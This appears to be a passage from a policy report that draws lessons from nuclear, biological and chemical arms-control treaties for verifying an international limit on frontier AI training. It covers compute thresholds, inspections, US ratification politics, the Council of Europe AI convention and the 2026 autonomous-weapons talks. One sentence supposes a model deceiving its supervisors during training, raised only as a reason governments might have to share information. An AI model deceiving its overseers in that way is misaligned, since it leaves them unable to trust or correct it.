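In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to freeze missile numbers, because a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972 it had caught up. By then each side could also count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

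The two governments limited defences, even though defences protect people, because if one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. Both came to see that they could spend huge sums on this competition without becoming safer.

SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, a large gap like the one the Washington treaty had left for cruisers. Both sides fitted missiles with multiple warheads, and their warhead totals rose several-fold during the 1970s. The two countries signed a follow-up treaty, SALT II, in 1979 that would have limited this practice. The United States never ratified it, because President Carter asked the Senate to suspend consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

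### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was the first to abolish a class of nuclear missile. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles and could visit its former missile bases at short notice.

Only a few years earlier, in 1983, Soviet negotiators had walked out when the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West. In 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also restrict the American missile-defence programme. He also accepted on-site inspection and much larger cuts than the Americans had to make. This supports Vaynman's view that a change of leadership can make arms control possible.

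The inspections had to check compliance without exposing other secrets. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors stayed at the gate and X-rayed large containers leaving the factory, so they didn't need to tour it. The United States had earlier demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere, but it retreated when officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American facilities. Both sides evidently faced the trade-off between monitoring and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

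A complete ban also made some violations easier to recognise, since any SS-20 missile found after the deadline was illegal. This partly offset the difficulty of verifying a limit of zero. A complete ban would help less with AI, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work.

The INF Treaty also avoided the dispute that had divided Baruch and Gromyko. Both sides destroyed missiles on a shared timetable while inspectors watched, and each kept thousands of other nuclear weapons in case the deal collapsed. START also cut long-range weapons in stages, over seven years. An AI agreement could do the same if each side could reduce its chips or training in small matching steps, but a complete halt would be harder to arrange this way.

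### How the treaties came apart

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after thirty years. The treaty had fixed a balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, but President George W. Bush argued that it prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as its terms provided, so the two governments had no agreed way to settle the dispute through inspections. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party to the treaty, was free to build missiles of the banned ranges.

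New START expired in February 2026. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed ten years plus an extension of up to five, which the parties had already used, so they would have needed a new agreement even if relations had been good.

They did not negotiate one. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits while the two countries worked on a new framework. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that included China. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

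On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association doubts the dialogue adds much, because the three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the size of the American, Russian or Chinese nuclear arsenal.

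### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

Nuclear technology, like AI, had valuable civilian uses, and Barnard and colleagues designed their 1946 plan around that problem. The most common objection to the nuclear comparison, that AI is a commercial technology, is therefore weaker than it first appears. But in 1946 there was almost no civilian nuclear industry to take over, whereas an international AI authority would have to control data centres that private companies already run for paying customers. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers have proposed an international monopoly on advanced AI research modelled on the 1946 plan, and expect it to meet some of the same obstacles.

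A more serious difference is that AI spreads as software. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who steals a trained model can copy it without limit and run a copy on far fewer chips than it took to train. A treaty would therefore have to stop dangerous models from being trained, because recovering every copy afterwards would be close to impossible.

States may also get less warning of a secret AI project. Barnard and colleagues wanted danger signals early enough for other states to respond, and Baruch estimated that they would have twelve months. Nobody can offer a comparable figure for a secret AI project, particularly one that uses existing data centres.

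Leaders have also seen what nuclear weapons do. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Finke is more optimistic, and assumes that states negotiating an AI limit would fear AI about as much as states feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He notes that leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the two risks. Their signatures are weak evidence of what presidents fear, though. Kennedy had managed a nuclear crisis himself, and even after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, states took eighteen years to agree on a limit.

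The best reply to these objections is that advanced AI depends on a scarce physical input, as nuclear weapons do. Barnard and colleagues thought control was feasible because every route to a bomb required uranium. Training a frontier model requires large numbers of advanced chips. A few factories make nearly all of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. New chips may be easier to control at the source than uranium, which many countries can mine. They also become outdated within years, while a stockpile of enriched uranium lasts for centuries.

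Existing chips are a harder problem, because companies have already sold millions of them and the chips do not give off radiation that an inspector could detect. A treaty would have to start with an inventory, much as the 1946 plan would have started with a survey of the world's uranium.

The comparison is weakest over the long run. Barnard and colleagues wrote that control would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay, iron or another common material, and they were confident that physics ruled this out. There is no comparable guarantee that dangerous AI will always need many advanced chips, because algorithms keep improving. Controls on chips could probably delay dangerous AI, but they are unlikely to work indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if limits fail, since it would make whoever builds superintelligence first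 more likely to know how to control it.

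## Biological and chemical weapons: inspection against national sovereignty

Two treaties ban weapons that states can make with ordinary civilian equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history after signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate that can enter private companies' plants. The chemical convention is probably the best existing model for inspecting AI companies, because its negotiators had to work out how foreign inspectors could check a business without learning its secrets.

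### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

The biological convention forbids parties to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, so a violation can depend on what the scientists intend. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the power to veto any action.

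Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which developed germ weapons under cover of civilian pharmaceutical work. At its height, the whole Soviet programme employed perhaps 60,000 people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, but some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The 1946 atomic plan had warned of this kind of suspicion.

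In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected the plant, but some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible, and outsiders had no right to go and check. The size of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia then let American and British teams visit some civilian sites, but the visits soon stopped, and it kept its military biological sites closed.

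Satellites could photograph the buildings but not what was growing inside them. If an AI treaty relied on satellites alone, the parties might likewise have to wait for a defector to learn about a violation.

### Why the United States rejected inspections in 2001

Negotiators in Geneva spent six and a half years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. By July 2001 they had a 218-page compromise text. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported it as the basis for an agreement. On 25 July the United States rejected the text and said no amendment could save it, and the talks collapsed because they required consensus.

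In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley explained the decision by comparing biology with chemistry. A limited number of plants make the ingredients for chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. A treaty can require states to declare every such plant, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and the list kept changing. Under the draft, states would have declared a nearly random selection of facilities, and inspectors would have visited a sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

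Mahley also thought the visits would do harm. A drug plant's total capacity reveals how large a market its owner expects, and the way its equipment is arranged can reveal how it keeps costs down. A company that hid this information from inspectors might look guilty. The United States also had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks and did not want to expose it. Some of that work was secret and legally sensitive, including a CIA project that tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet.

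Mahley was probably right that nobody could list every relevant laboratory. But the protocol's supporters wanted to make any government planning a secret programme less confident that it could stay hidden, and did not expect to find every weapon. Investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, which the negotiators had discussed, would have been valuable after Sverdlovsk. But the talks might have failed even without the American rejection, because some states wanted an end to export controls on biotechnology in return for accepting inspections.

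By Mahley's reasoning, training a frontier AI model is currently closer to chemistry than to biology, because an undeclared site with enough chips to do it would be hard to explain. Running a finished model is closer to biology, since many ordinary data centres can do it. If better algorithms reduce the hardware that training needs, training will also become more like biology, and a treaty based on declared sites will stop working.

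### What chemical plants declare, and what inspectors check

The chemical convention requires its 193 parties to destroy their chemical weapons and never make more. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the convention's inspections. By 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes in all.

Each party begins by declaring any chemical weapons it has and much of its civilian chemical industry. Under rules that the OPCW publishes, a state with chemical weapons must secure its stores and may take weapons out only to destroy them. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with little peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains weapon ingredients with some commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains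 chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and now goes into making plastics.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government must declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and inspectors may visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes. An AI treaty could set similar thresholds for compute, one for reporting a training run and a higher one for inspecting it.

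A routine inspection requires no accusation of wrongdoing. The team checks whether the plant matches its declaration and looks for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. For a Schedule 3 plant, the government gets five days' notice and the visit lasts no more than a day. National officials accompany the inspectors. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells these escorts in a guide to protect the plant's confidential information and clear up misunderstandings.

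Parties to the convention can also update it to cover new weapons. Its schedules are in an annex, which, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, has the same legal force as the main text. Parties can change the schedules through a simplified procedure, without each ratifying the change. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which Russian operatives had used in England the year before. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure to lower its compute thresholds as algorithms improved.

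### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so they would miss a secret factory. A party that suspects one can request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The request must identify the site, the rule in question and the grounds for suspicion. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The OPCW chooses a team with no nationals of either state, though the accuser may send an observer.

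The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the timetable. The arrival times below refer to when the team reaches an airport or other point of entry, and some declared sites must open sooner.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| **At least 12 hours before arrival** | The accused state learns which site the team will inspect |
| **12 hours after arrival** | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
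| **36 hours after arrival** | The state brings the team to the edge of the site |
| **108 hours after arrival** | The state lets the team inside |
| **84 hours of inspection** | The team finishes, unless the state agrees to an extension |

An accused government could therefore keep inspectors out for up to five days after learning which site was under suspicion. This delay is tolerable for chemical weapons because inspectors can watch the exits and take air and soil samples from outside, and chemical traces are hard to remove completely. But inspectors may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. At an AI laboratory, someone could walk out with a model on a drive, send it over a network or delete it. An AI treaty would need much shorter deadlines for access, or tamper-resistant records that began long before anyone suspected a violation.

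Once the inspectors are inside, they negotiate with the host over what they may see. Under this arrangement, called managed access, the host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons if it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. The host's staff may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also limit sample analysis to detecting banned chemicals and their breakdown products. At a factory that makes a secret rocket fuel, for example, inspectors could test for nerve agents without learning the fuel's recipe. If the host has covered a large tank, it might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from a doorway.

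The host may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. If inspectors may enter ten of a site's 50 buildings, they have a 20% chance of choosing the right one when the illegal work is in a single building, and about a 69% chance of entering at least one when it is in five. Random access is therefore better at finding large programmes than small ones, which suits a limit on frontier training because a very large run might fill several halls.

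Managed access is a good practical response to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because it gives inspectors the evidence they need while revealing fewer other secrets. But it still leaves the host much discretion. The convention forbids a state to use these protections to hide a violation, and inspectors must report how well the state cooperated, but a guilty state may prefer being reported for poor cooperation to having its weapons discovered.

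No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has accused other parties of violations. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence and could be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that after Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in prison, several states took the milder step of asking Russia for clarification under the article that allows challenge inspections. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but an AI treaty should probably also include some random surprise visits, so that inspections can take place without a government having to make an accusation.

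### How the Senate answered the sovereignty objections

President George H. W. Bush's administration signed the chemical convention in January 1993. President Clinton's administration called off a Senate vote in 1996 because it expected to lose. On 24 April 1997, five days before the convention entered into force, the Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour.

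The U.S. Senate (1997) passed a resolution with 28 conditions. The convention does not allow reservations to its articles, so the Senate mostly told the president how to carry it out under American law. Several conditions responded to complaints that the convention would violate American sovereignty.

Opponents objected to foreign officials entering private property. The National Center for Public Policy Research warned that inspectors could enter even private homes without a warrant (*Defeat the Chemical Weapons Treaty*, 1997). Before the vote, Clinton announced a deal requiring warrants for involuntary searches (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997). Under condition 28, if an owner refuses a routine inspection, American officials must obtain an administrative warrant, which doesn't require evidence of a crime. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal warrant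 based on probable cause.

This also answered most of the constitutional objection to searches. The convention requires a state to give as much access as its constitution allows, and if a judge refused a warrant, the United States would have to address the concern in some other way. But another state's evidence might be too weak or too secret to show to an American judge. A year later Congress created a larger loophole by allowing the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a right the convention does not give states. Mahley conceded in 2001 that other states could in theory abuse the kinds of conditions the United States needed for ratification.

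For AI, Congress could reduce the warrant problem by making advance consent to inspection a condition of operating a very large cluster of chips. Courts have accepted warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing.

Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets. The convention limits inspectors to information relevant to the suspected violation, and the inspected state can ask the OPCW to keep confidential details out of the final report. The U.S. Senate added a condition that samples collected in the United States be analyzed there. If an OPCW employee deliberately leaked an American company's secrets and caused it a loss, the OPCW would have to waive that person's legal immunity or lose half of the annual American contribution. That contribution was capped at $25 million in 1997, so the largest penalty was about $12.5 million. A penalty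 of that size would be far too small to protect an AI company, whose stolen model could be worth billions.

Senators also objected to an outside body judging American conduct. The OPCW has little power to punish anyone. Its inspectors report facts, and member states decide how to respond. They can suspend a violator's rights or refer a serious case to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The Senate told the president to judge other countries' compliance independently and, if a serious violation lasted more than a year, to ask senators whether they still supported staying in the convention.

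The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, can identify violators more easily than it can stop them. Its investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined the convention in 2013. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and the strongest penalty the parties imposed was to suspend Syria's voting rights in the OPCW. An AI treaty with the same structure would depend heavily on the parties' willingness to retaliate on their own.

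A party can also weaken the OPCW by not paying its dues. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the organisation lacked a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because of unpaid American contributions. Its director-general told staff that operational activities would pause in December. An AI inspectorate should probably collect several years' funding in advance, so that one government could not halt inspections by withholding a payment.

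### Why the convention passed

Negotiators left five other conditions to separate votes, and the Senate removed all of them. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* calls these "killer" conditions because they would have stopped the president from ratifying. One would have required confirmation that the United States could detect violations with high confidence, and another would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify. In the final resolution, the Senate noted the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor the convention. A Senate majority was therefore willing to accept imperfect verification, which any AI treaty would also have.

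Circumstances were unusually favourable, though. A 1985 law had already committed the United States to destroying its chemical weapons, so the convention mainly required other countries to do the same. The American chemical industry supported ratification, partly because it would lose export sales if the United States stayed outside the convention. Former presidents Bush and Ford, both Republicans, also endorsed it. Even so, more than four years passed between signature and approval.

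### What inspectors would see in an AI laboratory

To check a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips a company had and how long it used them. They would also need to know enough about the work to tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. If the treaty limited dangerous capabilities, they might have to test the model itself.

Some methods from chemical inspections would fail in an AI laboratory. Inspectors would need to examine the computers, so covering them and logging them off would hide the evidence. Restricted chemical sampling is a better model. If engineers could build an equivalent test for AI that both sides trusted, it would report only whether a training run had exceeded the limit.

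The most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Inspectors could not memorise such a large file, and a company could forbid phones, drives and network connections. The main danger would be any measuring device the inspectors connected to the company's computers, since the company might suspect that the device could copy the weights.

Algorithms are harder to protect because an expert might remember a useful training method after seeing a few lines of code or hearing one conversation. Inspectors who understood the work well enough to recognise a violation would also be most able to use what they learned. Competitors could infer a company's plans even from the size of its cluster and the dates of its training runs, much as a drug plant's capacity reveals its market.

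A compute cap can be enforced with limited inspection, which is a strong reason to base a treaty on compute. Inspectors need to learn how much computation took place, but most details of the method can stay hidden. If the treaty also restricted research on better algorithms, inspectors would have to read code and question scientists about unpublished ideas. Companies and governments would probably resist this far more strongly.

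Military work would be the hardest case. The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts national security activities, but the same exemption in a treaty on superintelligence would let each government build it in a military laboratory. Managed access would be better than an exemption, although governments might still refuse it. Finke expects states to care less about sovereignty when they believe the danger is great, and notes that fear of nuclear war led states to accept unprecedented international inspections. If leaders see AI mainly as a source of wealth and military power, they will have little reason to accept foreign inspectors at their best laboratories.

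### What a government must be able to order at home

The chemical convention binds governments, but private companies own most of the relevant plants. Each party must therefore make the banned activities illegal and establish a national authority to deal with the OPCW. India's explanation of its law, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, says the authority would have to collect data continuously from industrial units across the country. The United States ratified in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing law until October 1998, and it did not carry out an important part of the deal, opening its commercial plants to inspectors, until 2000, about three years after ratifying.

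An AI treaty would require similar powers. A government would have to make companies report their chips and large training runs, let inspectors in, and stop a run that broke the rules. It would also need penalties large enough to deter a company that might earn billions from a forbidden model.

The United States gained some of this control in 2026, but on an uncertain legal basis. In June, President Trump issued an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", yet calls for a government benchmark that a mandatory system would need. Just Security argues that a licensing requirement would have needed authority from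 an existing law or a new one.

The government intervened anyway. That same month it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models until July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become permanent. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of government interventions in individual companies, made without clear rules.

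Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the outcome a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise describes the framework as voluntary in name only. By October the government had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, American companies might be unable to let international inspectors test their models.

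These events show that Washington can delay a release, but they are weak evidence that it could keep a promise to limit training. The ban on foreign users relied on export controls, which restrict who receives a technology and do not clearly allow the government to stop an American company from developing it at home. Companies may also comply with informal pressure for a few weeks but go to court over a restriction lasting years. China would have good reason to doubt an American promise that depended on an unpublished framework and the goodwill of a few executives.

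Even a new law might not cover everything, because it is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download. A treaty could not remove these limits, because the Constitution overrides treaties in American law. A cap on training runs would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing weights, since it restricts the use of machines and does not directly forbid publishing information.

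### Whether the Senate would approve an AI treaty

The US Senate is unlikely to approve a strict AI treaty by the required two-thirds vote in the near future. The treaty would require the United States to limit an industry it leads, whereas the chemical convention covered weapons it had already decided to destroy. AI companies might also oppose inspections, which chemical companies had learned to accept. In 1999, the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that the United States could detect cheating.

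The Senate could still approve a treaty. It approved the INF Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010. President Reagan's long record of distrusting the Soviet Union helped him persuade Republicans to support the INF Treaty. A president with a similar reputation on China might win the 67 votes needed after a serious AI accident, particularly if the largest AI companies wanted the same limits for their Chinese rivals.

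A president could instead make an executive agreement, which binds the United States under international law without a two-thirds Senate vote. The 1963 hotline agreement was one. A president could probably agree alone to report AI accidents to China, exchange safety research, or restrict how the American government uses AI, because these measures rely mainly on powers the president already has.

But a president could not use such an agreement to create new crimes or spend money that Congress had not approved. Ordering companies to stop training would also be legally risky. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not authorised the seizure. An agreement that gave Chinese inspectors access to American data centres would almost certainly need a new law.

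Congress could provide that law by approving an executive agreement in both houses, as it did for the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. Ordinary legislation usually needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so this route requires only seven fewer than a treaty, and the House must also approve. The Senate might also object, because condition 25 of its 1997 resolution declared that it would consider agreements limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. Supporters of an AI agreement could reply that a commercial training run is not an armament, but that would be harder to argue if they had justified the limits by comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

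A later president can easily abandon an executive agreement, but a treaty is only somewhat more secure. Presidents withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties without asking the Senate to vote again. A domestic law is harder to undo because repealing it requires Congress. The most realistic approach for the United States may therefore be to pass a law on reporting and inspecting large training runs first, then use those powers to support a modest executive agreement with China. If the two governments later negotiated a stricter treaty, the Senate would be voting on limits that American companies already knew how to follow.

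## Binding rules that exist and talks at the United Nations

Governments have written one binding treaty on AI in general, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, and have spent more than ten years discussing another on autonomous weapons. Neither would limit how powerful a model anyone may train. The Framework Convention mainly protects people from harmful uses of AI, and it leaves out defence and most research. Governments have not yet begun negotiating a weapons treaty, because Russia and the United States opposed negotiations in November 2026.

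### What the Framework Convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped draft it.

Each party must have laws or other measures that keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a public agency's AI system denied someone a disability benefit, for example, the government would have to make sure that the agency had documented the system, that the applicant could learn enough to contest the decision, and that some authority would hear a complaint.

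Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems and, where appropriate, require testing before first use. They must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but each government decides which uses those are, so it could comply by considering a ban and rejecting it.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, which include nearly every frontier developer, each party can either apply the convention's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. The European Union chose to apply the obligations through its existing AI Act. Norway also chose to apply them, while Ukraine chose other measures.

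### Why the convention would not slow a race

The convention has three exemptions that matter for an AI race. It does not cover national defence. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

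Together these exemptions cover most of the work that would matter in a race. If a company were training a model far more capable than any rival's, the research exemption would normally apply until the company made the model available, and the defence exclusion would apply to an army training the same model. The convention does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether a company could let its own staff use a powerful model for months and still call it research.

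The drafters had little choice about excluding defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already kept it outside the organisation's work. They did choose to exempt national security and research, so those exemptions are better evidence of what states would accept. They suggest that governments will accept rules about how AI treats individuals much more readily than rules about what their security agencies and leading companies may build.

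One duty does apply to research. Parties must share, "as appropriate", information about AI developments that could seriously affect human rights or democracy, including risks that appear during research. If a company found during training that its model was deceiving its supervisors, its government might have to tell the other parties. This could be useful because, in Abraham and colleagues' account, cooperation depends on both rivals knowing about the danger. But governments would decide what was appropriate to share, and China has not signed.

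### Weak follow-up, and one ratification

Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, parties must report on what they have done. They also meet to discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the text. Each must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. There are no international inspectors or penalties. Parties settle disputes by negotiation, and any party can leave on three months' notice.

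Amendments take effect only after every party has accepted them. That may be tolerable for general principles, but changing a compute threshold would require a faster process, like the simplified procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: the European Union and 20 states, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Israel. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect at least three months after that requirement is met. It therefore could not take effect before February 2027.

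This is slow for a treaty that requires so little, but it doesn't prove that governments have turned against it. The Chemical Weapons Convention had much wider support and still took more than four years to enter into force.

China could not easily join the convention. It is outside the Council of Europe and did not help draft the text, so it would need an invitation, which the Council can issue only after the convention is in force and every party has agreed. The convention therefore can't currently bind both of the main rivals in AI.

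### The draft rules on autonomous weapons

States discuss military AI, which the Council of Europe left out, in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has separate protocols that restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. All the main military powers belong to it. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

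In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, "without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as those that opposed one. The experts met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from that December, covers any weapon system that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator stepping in, even if a person has told it what sort of target to look for. The draft would prohibit using such weapons when their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require.

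The draft also recommends human judgement and control suited to the situation. It says commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and should be able to switch the weapon off. For example, a commander might release drones to attack tanks in one valley for an hour, but not leave them to hunt for days over an unlimited area. These limits are the most practical part of the draft, since many of its prohibitions repeat existing law, but it only recommends the limits, using the word "should".

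In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) identified two important gaps in a later version of the draft. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. Negotiators had also removed a rule restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Without that rule, a weapon might attack a bus because it had recently carried soldiers, even though civilians were using it again. The ICRC still considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

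The December draft has no international verification. States would review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. Outside checks would be very difficult. A drone that waits for human approval and one that does not may differ only in their software, so an inspector could not tell which kind a state had by counting its drones.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript of their last session, the chairman explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or main function. This is sensible because, as the biological convention shows, a rule that depends on intentions is hard to check. A treaty on frontier AI would face the same choice between limiting what a model can do and limiting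 what its developer means to do with it.

The consensus was weak. Turkey joined on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, and that even the paragraphs containing "must" only restated states' existing duties. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

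The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the positions governments set out at a preparatory meeting the following week. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could make it easier to follow the laws of war, and wanted each state to decide how humans should control them. The United States praised the experts' report but asked for several more years of technical work and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

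China supported the development of rules in general terms and called for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not ask for a binding treaty in that statement. India wanted further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. France was the only one of these six powers to say it would support a mandate to negotiate, though it was willing to accept less. Britain mainly wanted to preserve the existing consensus.

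### How the November conference lost its treaty

Most governments wanted a binding agreement. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of one and only about a dozen against. During the November conference, the group counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating one. Even 98 is a clear majority of the parties, but a majority is not enough under the consensus rule.

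In October the Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, notes that seven countries had wanted to finish a year earlier. The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Over the next five days the proposal became steadily weaker, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes:

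| When | What the proposal would have had states do |
|---|---|
| **23 October** | Negotiate a binding protocol and complete a draft by 2028 |
| **Thursday evening, 19 November** | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a "protocol" or an "instrument" |
| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to clarify and codify existing law |
| **Saturday, about 2:00** | Negotiate an "instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
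| **Saturday, by 3:30** | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Under the last version, which the conference adopted, experts will work on a text on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

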